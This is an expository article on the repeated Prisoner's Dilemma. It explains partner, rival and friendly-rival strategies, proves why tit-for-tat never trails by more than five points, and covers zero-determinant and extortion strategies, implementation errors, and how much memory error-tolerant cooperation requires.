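# Cooperating without ever losing in repeated games: what is proved, and what learning agents find

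## What it means to cooperate and never lose

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R, and if both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation T and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff S. The running example here uses the values R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Against a cooperator, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and against a defector, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

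In general, the game requires T > R > P > S. Psychologists and evolutionary theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With Axelrod's numbers, taking turns averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

Repetition changes the problem because players can respond to each other's moves. In the 1950s Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had colleagues at the RAND Corporation play the game over many rounds, and the players drifted towards cooperation. John Nash objected that this was no longer the same game, as Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) recount in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*. A strategy for the repeated game specifies a move after every possible history. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last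 move. TFT had the highest average score in Axelrod's first tournament without outscoring any co-player in a head-to-head match. It succeeded by cooperating with every co-player that would cooperate, and it never fell far behind any of them. The question is whether a strategy can guarantee both against every possible co-player.

The usual measure is the long-run average, which is the limit of a player's average payoff over the first n rounds as n grows. No finite number of opening rounds affects this limit. For example, a TFT player who meets a constant defector loses the first round by 5 points and ties all the others, so the gap between their averages after n rounds is 5/n, which goes to zero. Against an erratic co-player, the average may never settle. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin, 2012) handles this by proving its results for every value the average keeps returning to.

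### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

Suppose Alice commits to a strategy and Bob may do anything. The pairs of average payoffs they can reach, with Alice's on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, fill a quadrilateral. Its corners are (1, 1) for mutual defection, (3, 3) for mutual cooperation, and (5, 0) and (0, 5) for one player exploiting the other in every round.

Alice's strategy is a partner strategy if two copies of it cooperate fully and Bob can never average more than R against it. In the picture, this means Bob's average payoff is on or below the horizontal line at height 3. He may still do better than Alice. At (1, 2) he earns twice what she does, but he would have earned more by cooperating. Two copies of a partner strategy form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone.

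A rival strategy keeps Alice's average at or above Bob's, whatever he does. Here the border is the diagonal, and the remaining payoff pairs form the triangle with corners (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 0). When both players make the same move they earn the same, so their payoffs differ only in rounds where one of them cooperates alone. The difference in each such round is T − S, or 5 points. Alice therefore never loses if, in the long run, she is the lone cooperator no more often than Bob is.

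Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, gave the name friendly rival to a strategy that is both a partner and a rival. Its region is the rival's triangle, and two copies of it must also reach the corner (3, 3). Any rival that cooperates fully with its own copy is automatically a partner, because Bob's payoff never exceeds 3 in that triangle.

Six classic strategies show how the classes divide. The figures are long-run averages when nobody makes mistakes.

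| Strategy | Rule | With its own copy | Against AllD (own average, AllD's average) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllD | Always defect | 1 | 1, 1 | Rival |
| AllC | Always cooperate | 3 | 0, 5 | Neither |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the co-player's last move | 3 | 1, 1 | Friendly rival |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | 3 | 1, 1 | Friendly rival |
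| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | Cooperate first; repeat the last move after a payoff of 3 or 5, change it after 0 or 1 | 3 | 0.5, 3 | Partner, just |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | As TFT, but forgive each defection with probability 1/4 | 3 | 0.75, 2 | Partner |

If Alice plays TFT, her average payoff and Bob's come out equal, on the diagonal, because he can exploit her again only after letting himself be exploited. If she plays grim trigger, Bob can exploit her only once. After that she always defects, and if he goes back to cooperating, she gets 5 a round and he gets nothing.

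GTFT could be only slightly more generous and still be a partner. A constant defector averages 2 against it, well short of 3, but a co-player who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 2.875. If GTFT forgave with probability 1/3, the alternator would average exactly 3, and at any higher probability GTFT would no longer be a partner.

WSLS is a borderline case. Against AllD it alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and defecting, which earns it 1. AllD alternates between 5 and 1, which averages exactly 3. Whether WSLS counts as a partner therefore depends on the definition. Akin's strict definition requires that if Bob averages R or more, both players average exactly R. WSLS fails that test, since Alice averages only 0.5. *Partners or rivals?* (Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund, 2015) calls a strategy that meets only the weaker condition a mild partner, while *Conditional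 cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) requires only that full cooperation be a Nash equilibrium. If the reward were 3.1 instead of 3, WSLS would meet even the strict definition. The distinction disappears for friendly rivals, because if Bob averages 3, a rival Alice averages at least 3 too, and the two averages can't add up to more than 6, so both average exactly 3.

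Rivals, too, have several names, including competitive, defensible and unbeatable, with slightly different meanings. An unbeatable strategy limits the co-player's lead in total points to a fixed maximum, however long the match (5 points for TFT). *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) also requires this guarantee to hold for any opening move, which the definition of a rival does not.

Exact friendly rivalry is possible only in endless games where later rounds count as much as early ones. If the game may stop after each round, the first round always carries some weight, and Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund show that no strategy can then be both a partner and a rival. A partner must never defect first, or it would miss full cooperation with its copy, and a rival must never cooperate first, or AllD would finish ahead. The loss can be small, though. With a 1 per cent chance of stopping after each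 round, TFT trails AllD by an average of 0.05 points a round.

### Level with the co-player, or safe on one's own

"Never losing" can be relative or absolute. The rival's guarantee is relative, meaning that Alice's average never drops below Bob's. Under an absolute guarantee, her average would never drop below what she can secure alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is P, which is 1 here. She can secure it by always defecting, and no strategy can guarantee more, because Bob might always defect too.

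With Axelrod's payoffs, the first guarantee implies the second. The two players' combined payoff in a round is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a player who always has at least half of the total has at least 1. The same argument works whenever T + S is at least 2P.

It breaks down when being exploited is very costly. If S is lowered to −5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Alice plays TFT while Bob alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. She copies each of his moves one round late, so they take turns exploiting each other, and each averages (5 − 5)/2 = 0. Alice has not fallen behind Bob, but she would have been better off never cooperating.

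A strategy can satisfy both guarantees and still earn little. AllD does so, yet it earns 1 against TFT when cooperating would have earned it 3. Hilbe and colleagues report a similar gap between winning and earning in laboratory experiments that matched people with two kinds of computer program. An extortionate program, built to keep the larger share of any gains, outscored every person it met, but a generous program that let people come out ahead earned more on average.

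The case for a guarantee is strongest for an agent that will meet others repeatedly and cannot know in advance what they are, as is common for software. Its designer could instead choose the strategy that scores best in simulation, but those scores depend heavily on which opponents are included. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that performed consistently well. Strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider range of opponents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the work, *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025). A friendly rival's guarantee does not depend on predicting the opponents. It also holds when they know the strategy, which matters for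 code that others may inspect or copy. Murase and Baek even recommend publishing the strategy, since a co-player who knows it can do no better than adopt it.

### One slip

TFT and Grim trigger are friendly rivals only if nobody makes a mistake. An implementation error occurs when a player makes the opposite of the intended move, with some small probability e in each round. Both players see the move that was actually made, whereas in a perception error a player misreads what happened.

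If two TFT players, Alice and Bob, have been cooperating and Bob defects once by accident, Alice copies his defection in the next round while Bob copies her earlier cooperation. They then swap moves every round, taking turns exploiting each other, as Yi, Baek and Choi (2016) describe in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*. Each averages 2.5 per round during this alternation, which only another slip can end. That second slip is equally likely to restore cooperation or to cause mutual defection, which lasts until a third slip starts the alternation again. Over a very long match, the players spend a quarter of the rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation. Each averages 2.25 per round, the same as if both players chose their moves by tossing coins.

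Halving the error rate e does not raise the average, because every phase lasts twice as long and the proportions stay the same. The average stays near 2.25 unless e is exactly zero. Grim trigger does worse, because a single mistake leads both players to defect from then on, and their averages fall towards 1.

Both strategies remain rivals throughout, but they lack efficiency, which requires two copies of a strategy to cooperate almost always as the error rate goes to zero. WSLS is efficient. After Bob's slip, Alice has received 0 and changes to defection, while Bob has received 5 and repeats his defection. Both then get 1 and change again, so cooperation is back two rounds after the mistake. GTFT also recovers, as soon as one of the players happens to forgive. But AllD outscores both WSLS and GTFT.

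Errors also make the rival's test stricter. An error can lead to histories that the strategy would never produce by itself, so Murase and Baek require that Alice not fall behind Bob from any starting position. This ensures that any loss relative to Bob vanishes as errors become rare.

An accidental defection looks the same as a deliberate attack. Say Alice and Bob have cooperated for a thousand rounds, and then Bob defects. He may be a copy of Alice who defected by mistake, in which case she has to find a way back to cooperation to count as a partner. He may also be testing what he can get away with, and then she has to retaliate to count as a rival. Alice sees the same record in both cases, so her next move must be the same.

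Simple patience leaves Alice open to exploitation. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, tolerates isolated slips, but it never responds to a Bob who defects every other round, and he averages 4 to Alice's 1.5. A quota of, say, one free defection per thousand rounds doesn't work either, since an exploiter can use up the quota exactly and gain 5 points each time. Simple retaliation also fails, as the TFT pair shows. To tell a slip from exploitation, Alice has to remember how the trouble began and look at what Bob does next. Exhaustive computer searches have established that friendly rivals that cope with errors do exist, but they all need to remember more than one round.

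### Memory and machines

One of the two standard ways to measure how much a strategy has to remember is to count rounds. A memory-m strategy depends only on both players' moves in the last m rounds. For m = 1 there are four possible histories, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A strategy is then a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each history in that order. TFT is (1, 0, 1, 0), WSLS is (1, 0, 0, 1) and GTFT is (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4).

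With memory m, there are 2^(2m) possible histories. A strategy that never randomises picks C or D for each one, so there are 16 such strategies with memory one, 65,536 with memory two, and about 1.84 × 10^19 with memory three.

The second measure is the number of states a strategy needs when it is written as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the players' moves then determine the next state. TFT needs two states. It cooperates in the first and defects in the second, and it goes to the first when the co-player cooperates and to the second when the co-player defects. Grim trigger also has two states, but it never leaves the second. AllC and AllD need one state each.

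Any memory-m strategy that does not randomise can be turned into an automaton by treating each possible history as a state. This automaton usually has far more states than it needs. Murase and Baek (2019), in *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, shrink it by merging states that lead to the same future moves whatever the co-player does. For TFT, the histories CC and DC merge into the cooperating state, and CD and DD into the defecting one.

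TFT's weakness is that Alice's own moves don't affect the machine's state. If she defects by accident and Bob retaliates, the machine goes to its defecting state just as it would after an unprovoked attack, and she punishes him for punishing her. A variant called contrite tit-for-tat avoids this by tracking whether each player is in good or bad standing, so a player who defected by accident can accept the retaliation. It needs only four states, but no memory-m strategy can reproduce it, however large m is, because a player's standing can depend on events arbitrarily far back.

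## Proofs for play without mistakes: when copying cannot be beaten

If nobody makes mistakes, TFT's two states are enough for friendly rivalry. The proof takes only a few lines and uses the difference between the players' payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves.

### The payoff-difference game

Take any symmetric two-player game, meaning one where both players have the same options and face the same payoffs. Now replace each payoff with the player's lead over the other in that round. If choosing x against y pays π(x, y), the lead is Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x). Alice's lead is always Bob's deficit, so the new game is zero-sum. For the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, Alice's lead in a single round looks like this:

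| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 0 | −5 |
| Alice defects | 5 | 0 |

A rival strategy is then one whose long-run average in this game never drops below zero.

Every symmetric game with finitely many actions has such a strategy. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a finite zero-sum game can guarantee an expected result, called the value of the game, by choosing actions at random with the right probabilities. In a symmetric game the value must be zero, because any lead that Alice could guarantee, Bob could guarantee too, and they can't both be ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe choice is to play each move a third of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is to defect, and AllD is therefore a rival, since a defector either ties the round or wins it by 5.

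Adding cooperation is the hard part. If Alice cooperates in a fixed share of rounds whatever Bob does, AllD gains 5 points on her each time she does, so her cooperation has to depend on his moves, as it does in TFT.

### Why tit-for-tat never trails by more than 5 points

Suppose Alice plays TFT. Let a(t) be 1 if she cooperates in round t and 0 if she defects, and let b(t) be the same for Bob. His lead grows by T − S when she cooperates alone, shrinks by T − S when he does, and otherwise stays the same. The change in his lead in round t is therefore

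(T − S) × [a(t) − b(t)].

Alice copies Bob's last move, so b(t) = a(t+1), and the change becomes

(T − S) × [a(t) − a(t+1)].

When these changes are added up over n rounds, every term between the first and the last cancels. Bob's total lead is

(T − S) × [a(1) − a(n+1)].

TFT opens with cooperation, so a(1) is 1, and a(n+1) is Bob's move in round n. After every round, Bob is therefore level if he cooperated in that round and ahead by T − S if he defected.

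In the ten-round match below, Bob knows that Alice plays TFT and tries several ways of getting ahead. He opens by cooperating, defects twice in a row, alternates, and defects in the last round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (TFT) | C | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| Bob | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | D | C | D |
| Alice's payoff | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
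| Bob's payoff | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Bob's total lead | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Bob wins 27 to 22. He exploited Alice four times, but before each new attempt he had to cooperate while she defected, so he lost his lead. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth would have given him the same five-point lead with a higher score, 32 to 27.

Bob can get 5 points ahead only because Alice opens with cooperation. If she defected first and copied him from then on, a(1) would be 0 and he could never be ahead, but two players using that rule would defect for ever. The proof assumes nothing about Bob, who may randomise, remember the whole match or know Alice's strategy in advance.

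### Which games make copying safe

The terms cancel because each move has a fixed strength, 0 for cooperation and 5 for defection, and a player's lead in a round is the strength of their own move minus the strength of their opponent's. The same argument works in any symmetric game where every action x has a strength f(x) such that Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y). If Alice copies, Bob's total lead is the strength of his latest action minus the strength of her first one.

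Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove that these are the only symmetric two-player games where TFT is unbeatable, meaning that Bob's total lead never exceeds the largest lead possible in a single round. In games with more than two actions, TFT can open with any action and then repeats the co-player's last action.

To see why no other games qualify, suppose Bob goes through three actions in a cycle while Alice follows one step behind. If TFT is unbeatable, Bob can't gain over a full cycle, since he could then repeat it for ever. He can't gain by running the cycle backwards either. Running it backwards turns every lead into an equal deficit, so the leads around the cycle must add up to zero. If this holds for every three actions, each action can be given a strength equal to its lead over some fixed reference action.

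Economists call these games exact potential games. They are usually defined as games with a potential, a single function of both players' actions that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential can be 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one player defects and 3 if both do. Switching to defection against a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5 and the potential from 0 to 2. Against a defector, the payoff rises from 0 to 1 and the potential from 2 to 3. A symmetric two-player game has a potential exactly when its actions have strengths, so every such game with only two actions has one.

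The standard Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, also has this property. Suppose the price is 12 − x − y and production costs nothing, so the firm producing x earns x(12 − x − y). Both firms' profits contain the term −xy, which cancels when one profit is subtracted from the other, leaving (12x − x²) − (12y − y²). The strength of an output x is therefore 12x − x².

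If both firms produce 3, they earn 18 each, the most they can earn together when they share equally. If Bob then expands to 6, he still earns 18 but Alice earns only 9. If she opens at 3 and copies him, he can never lead her by more than this 9, because an output of 6 has the greatest strength. In the next round she produces 6 as well and the price falls to zero. To exploit her again, he must first cut his output and lose his lead.

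Other simple learning rules lack this protection. Suppose Alice instead chooses the most profitable reply to Bob's last output. If he always produces 6, her best reply is 3, so he gains 9 points on her in every round. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against computers running various learning algorithms. On average, the people easily beat every algorithm except one that copied whichever player had done better in the previous round.

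Copying does not guarantee a profit, however. As Duersch and colleagues recount, Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 1997 that if all firms in such a market copy the most successful one, and occasionally make small mistakes, they end up at the competitive output. Here that means each firm produces 6 and earns nothing.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how copying fails. If Alice opens with rock, Bob plays paper. She then copies his previous move each round, so he plays scissors, then rock, and so on, winning every round. No set of strengths could describe this game, since paper would have to be stronger than rock, scissors stronger than paper, and rock stronger than scissors.

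Even a consistent ranking isn't enough, because the margins also have to add up. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three actions, here called high, middle and low. High beats middle by 1 and middle beats low by 1, but high beats low by 10 rather than 2. If Alice plays TFT, Bob can go from middle to low to high and back to middle. He loses 1 point, gains 10 and loses 1, a net gain of 8 points every three rounds.

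A more selective rule, imitate-if-better, is safe in that game. Alice copies Bob's action only if he earned more than she did in the previous round, and otherwise repeats her own. Once she plays high, she never switches. Duersch and colleagues prove that Bob can exploit this rule without limit if and only if the game contains a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set, as in rock-paper-scissors.

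In the Prisoner's Dilemma, imitate-if-better is the same as grim trigger if it opens with cooperation. A defector never earns less than the co-player in the same round, so once the strategy defects, it never switches back.

### Strategies that control payoffs

TFT does more than a rival has to, since it makes the two players' long-run averages equal. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that TFT belongs to a much larger family of strategies that remember only one round and force a linear relation between the two averages, whatever the co-player does. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant because a determinant becomes zero in their derivation. Akin's argument gives the same result by the kind of cancellation used above.

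Alice's memory-one strategy (p1, p2, p3, p4) gives her probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with her move listed first. Subtracting (1, 1, 0, 0), the strategy of repeating one's own last move, gives (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), the expected change in her cooperation from one round to the next. If p2 is 0.3, her probability of cooperating drops by 0.7 after she cooperates and Bob defects. Over a whole match these changes can't add up to more than 1 or less than −1, because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so their average per round goes to zero as the match gets longer.

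A zero-determinant strategy ties these changes to the payoffs. There must be fixed numbers α, β and γ, with α and β not both zero, such that after each of the four outcomes

change in Alice's cooperation = α × (Alice's payoff) + β × (Bob's payoff) + γ.

Since the left side averages zero in the long run, so does the right side. If s_A and s_B are the two players' long-run averages, then

α s_A + β s_B + γ = 0.

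For TFT the four changes are (0, −1, 1, 0), and Alice's payoff minus Bob's is (0, −5, 5, 0). The changes are one fifth of the differences, so α = 1/5, β = −1/5 and γ = 0. Alice's and Bob's average payoffs must therefore be equal.

Some zero-determinant strategies are not rivals. Setting α = 0 lets Alice fix Bob's average payoff but not her own. If she plays (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), he averages exactly 2 whatever he does, but she averages only 0.75 if he always defects.

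Extortion is another special case. An extortionate strategy forces the relation

s_A − P = χ (s_B − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Alice's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times Bob's. To get this relation, she sets the change in her cooperation to φ × [(her payoff − P) − χ × (Bob's payoff − P)], where φ is a positive number small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson's example with χ = 3 is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). If Bob always cooperates, he averages about 1.91 and she averages 3.73.

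Bob can't do better than this against a fixed extortioner, since he can raise his own average only by raising hers three times as much. Press and Dyson also simulated a Bob who made small changes to his strategy whenever they raised his score, while Alice extorted with a factor of 5. In all ten runs they plotted, Alice reached her maximum of 3.94, and Bob ended up with 1.59. In later experiments, trained agents discovered extortion by themselves.

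With Axelrod's payoffs, extortionate strategies are rivals. The players' combined payoff is at least 2 in every round, so Bob's average can't be below 1, and Alice's gain over 1 is at least as large as his. But extortioners do badly against each other. When two copies play, each one's gain over 1 must be 3 times the other's, so both gains are zero and each copy averages 1, the payoff of mutual defection.

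If χ = 1, the players' average payoffs are equal and cooperation becomes possible. The strategies are (1, 1 − 5φ, 5φ, 0), with φ between 0 and 1/5. All of them are friendly rivals if they start by cooperating and nobody makes mistakes. TFT is the case φ = 1/5. With φ = 1/10, Alice defects half the time after Bob exploits her, and cooperates half the time after she exploits him.

These strategies differ in how far Alice can fall behind before the averages even out. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) proved that every zero-determinant strategy keeps the expected total of the quantity it controls within a fixed limit, however long the match. For the family above, the limit on Bob's expected lead is 1/φ, which is 5 points for TFT, the tightest in the family, and 10 for the slower version.

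Ueda's proof also covers matches in which the averages never settle. For example, Bob might alternate between stretches of cooperation and defection, each three times as long as the last. Both players' averages would keep swinging, but Bob's lead over a TFT player would still never exceed 5.

### When being unbeatable means controlling payoffs

The strengths that make TFT unbeatable also make it zero-determinant. When Alice copies Bob, the strength of her action changes by his strength minus hers, which is his lead in the round she copies. In games with many actions, a zero-determinant strategy ties the payoffs to a weighted sum of the changes in the probability of each action, and the strengths can serve as the weights. In *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, Ueda (2021) proved that for symmetric two-player games, TFT is zero-determinant exactly when the game is an exact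 potential game. Together with Duersch and colleagues' theorem, this means TFT is unbeatable exactly when it is zero-determinant.

One of Ueda's examples is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors, except that paper ties with rock. TFT isn't zero-determinant in this game, and a co-player who cycles through the actions wins two rounds out of three and ties the other. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, TFT averages −2/3 a round. Imitate-if-better can't lose without limit here, because nothing beats rock.

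The equivalence also means that TFT can never win in the long run, whereas imitate-if-better can. If imitate-if-better opens with defection against AllC, it keeps defecting and earns 5 a round while AllC earns 0. Imitate-if-better is unbeatable in every exact potential game but doesn't force a linear relation between the two average payoffs, so the equivalence holds for TFT but not for unbeatable strategies in general.

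With more than two players, Alice has to keep up with each of the others. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) identifies a class of symmetric games in which this is possible. In these games, every set of actions contains one that earns at least as much as any other player's action when everyone chooses from that set. Ueda proved that imitate-if-better, which here copies the highest earner, is unbeatable in all of these games. An unbeatable zero-determinant strategy also exists, except when all players always earn the same.

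The public goods game is the simplest example. Suppose four players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pot, which is then doubled and divided equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player gains 1. If one player holds back, that player gains 1.5 and the others gain 0.5. The unbeatable zero-determinant strategy is to contribute only if all the others contributed in the previous round. With two players, this is TFT. If everyone uses this strategy and contributes in the first round, they cooperate forever, but replacing one of them with a player who never contributes ends the cooperation.

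Not all the two-player results extend to games with more players. Ueda notes that imitate-if-better can lose in a Cournot market with more than two firms, even though that market is still a potential game. Ueda also proved that imitate-if-better can lose in every game outside his class, but only for games in which players who choose different actions never earn the same payoff. Whether this holds for other games remains open.

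Whether copying is unbeatable also depends on whom Alice copies. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* considers two identical games played side by side, in which Alice copies the player in her own role in the other game. In the paper's example, she decides how much apple juice her firm makes by copying Bob, who runs the firm's orange juice business and faces different competitors. In this setting, TFT and imitate-if-better are unbeatable only if a player's payoff doesn't depend on anyone else's action, a condition Ueda describes as "almost nonsense situations".

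In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, if Alice and Bob both cooperate, but her co-player defects while his cooperates, she earns 0 and he earns 3. Copying Bob doesn't help Alice, since they are already making the same move. TFT protects her only if she copies the player who gained at her expense, because copying that player's move lets her take the gain back.

Copying is unbeatable in slightly more games if Alice occasionally experiments. If she sometimes tries a random action after doing worse than Bob, she cannot be beaten in any game where one action gives the highest possible payoff whatever the others do. She eventually finds that action and then keeps playing it.

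### Mistakes, misreadings and unequal games

All these proofs assume that Alice copies accurately. If she makes the wrong move with a small probability e, the terms no longer cancel completely. Against a constant defector, each accidental cooperation puts her 5 points further behind, and she never makes them up. Bob's total lead then has no upper limit, although it grows by only about 5e a round, or 0.05 points if she makes a mistake once in a hundred rounds. Mistakes do far more damage to cooperation between two copies of TFT, whose average scores fall to 2.25.

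Misreading the co-player causes the same direct loss. If Alice mistakes Bob's defection for cooperation, she cooperates in the next round and loses 5 points if he defects again. TFT therefore generally stops equalising payoffs when players can misread each other, as *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* points out. The damage is also harder to repair than after an implementation error, because the players now have different records of what happened.

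Even when nobody makes mistakes, TFT need not equalise payoffs in asymmetric games. Nakamura and Ueda (2026) proved this in *On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* for two such games that alternate, so that the players are in the same position only on average.

Suppose the temptation is 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob in odd rounds, and the other way round in even rounds, with all other payoffs as before. Bob can exploit Alice in an even round, when it earns him 6, and let her exploit him in return in a later even round, when it earns her only 4. He gains 2 points on her every four rounds if he keeps repeating two cooperations followed by two defections, starting in an even round.

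Alice can fix this by adjusting her response to the size of the loss. If Bob exploits her and comes out 6 points ahead, she always retaliates, but if he comes out only 4 ahead, she forgives him with probability 1/3. After exploiting him, she always returns to cooperation if she came out 6 points ahead, and does so with probability 2/3 if she came out 4 ahead. Her probability of cooperating therefore always changes by one sixth of the payoff difference, so the average payoffs are equal again. In more lopsided games, no zero-determinant strategy can equalise the payoffs. One example is a game in which Alice comes out ahead in odd rounds when the players' moves match and behind when they differ, and the reverse holds in even rounds.

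If the game is unequal on average as well, the two requirements of friendly rivalry can conflict. Suppose mutual cooperation always gives Bob 4 points and Alice 3. Alice falls a point further behind each time they both cooperate, so no strategy lets her both cooperate fully and keep up with him.

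## Proofs about memory: what a small automaton can and cannot guarantee

TFT never falls more than 5 points behind, but two copies of it can't recover from a slip. A strategy that keeps the same bound and also recovers from slips needs more memory. How much more depends on whether one counts remembered rounds or internal states.

### Why one round is not enough

Of the 16 memory-one strategies that never randomise, only those that cooperate after mutual cooperation (CC) can keep two copies cooperating. A rival must defect after mutual defection (DD), or it would repeatedly cooperate while AllD defects. It must also defect after it cooperated and the co-player defected (CD), or AllD could exploit it in every round from then on. The two strategies that meet these conditions differ only in their move after DC, where TFT cooperates and Grim trigger defects. Neither is efficient, since two TFT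 players average 2.25 however rare errors are, and the average for two Grim players falls towards 1.

Random strategies have more room. Let p2 be Alice's probability of cooperating after CD, and p3 her probability after DC. Efficiency still requires her to cooperate with certainty after CC, and AllD still forces her to defect after DD. In the long run she must stop cooperating as often as she starts again. She can stop only after CD and start only after DC, so

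(1 − p2) × (share of CD rounds) = p3 × (share of DC rounds).

To be sure she won't fall behind, she needs CD rounds to be no more common than DC rounds. This requires p2 + p3 ≤ 1, with p2 < 1 so that AllD cannot exploit her forever.

Hilbe and colleagues derived the same limit on p2 + p3 for memory-one rivals in general, and showed that two co-players are enough to test for it. One is AllD. The other cooperates only after mutual defection, which lets Alice exploit him for one round, and then defects until she has stopped cooperating. If p2 is 0.5 and p3 is 0.8, he exploits her in an average of 1.6 rounds for each round in which she exploits him, so he gains an average of 3 points on her each time the cycle repeats.

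Now let two copies of such a rival play each other with rare errors. They leave mutual cooperation only when someone slips, and they leave mutual defection only when someone slips, so both states break down at the same rate. After a slip, one player is cooperating and the other defecting. From there they reach mutual cooperation in the next round with probability p2 × p3 and mutual defection with probability (1 − p2)(1 − p3). Otherwise one of them is again cooperating alone, and the same odds apply. In the long run, the share of rounds they spend in mutual cooperation is therefore

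p2 p3 / [p2 p3 + (1 − p2)(1 − p3)].

If p2 + p3 is at most 1, the first product is never larger than the second, so the share is at most one half, however small the error rate. The formula fails only for TFT, where both products are zero, and two TFT players both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds. No memory-one strategy, random or not, is a friendly rival when players make mistakes.

The proof rules out an exact guarantee but not a close approximation. Suppose p2 and p3 are both 1/2 and Alice also cooperates after mutual defection 1 per cent of the time. Bob can then outscore her by at most about 0.1 points a round. If one move in 10,000 goes wrong, two copies of her strategy cooperate about 99 per cent of the time. Alice must cooperate after mutual defection rarely enough to limit her loss but much more often than errors occur, so she needs some idea of the error rate.

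Alice has no way to recognise her own mistakes. After DC, her defection may have been a slip or retaliation, and the two call for different replies. Yi and colleagues point out that remembering one more round lets her tell which it was. If both players cooperated in the round before, her defection was a slip, and if Bob exploited her in that round, it was retaliation.

### Why larger groups need longer memories

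In a public goods game, n players each decide whether to cooperate by paying into a shared pot. A friendly rival is a strategy that cooperates fully with copies of itself and never earns less than any other member of the group. *Seven rules to avoid the tragedy of the commons* (Murase and Baek, 2018) proves that a friendly rival in this game must remember at least n rounds.

The proof starts from full defection. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are all defecting, and Charlie cooperates by accident. Alice sees that Bob is still defecting. He might always defect, so as a rival she has to keep defecting, and Bob has to do the same because of her. They can escape only if two of them cooperate by accident in the same round, so that the third sees nobody else defecting. In a group of n, n − 1 players must make this error together, which happens with a probability of order e^(n−1), where e is the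 error rate.

For cooperation to prevail as errors become rare, full cooperation must break down much less often than full defection does, so it has to survive any n − 1 slips. With three players and two rounds of memory, Murase and Baek found no strategy that achieves this among about 1.1 × 10^12 possible strategies. Even the most cooperative rivals among them cooperated fully in only about an eighth of rounds, because two slips could end full cooperation as well as full defection.

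The last step shows that surviving k slips takes more than k rounds of memory. Suppose Alice's strategy remembers only k rounds, yet copies of it can recover after one player slips up to k times in a row. Her co-players can use this against her:

1. Starting from full cooperation, they all defect and gain on her until she defects too.
2. They all return to cooperation while she is still defecting.
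3. From then on they act as if she had just slipped, and punish her as her own strategy would.

After k rounds, their original attack has dropped out of her memory. She sees only her own defections against players who had been cooperating, so she accepts the punishment and returns to full cooperation. The punishment makes up for what the others lost when they went back to cooperating, and they keep their gain from the first step. They can repeat this forever, so her strategy is not a rival. Setting k = n − 1 gives the minimum of n rounds, and the same reasoning gives a minimum of two rounds for two players.

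A longer record would have protected her by showing that the others had started the trouble.

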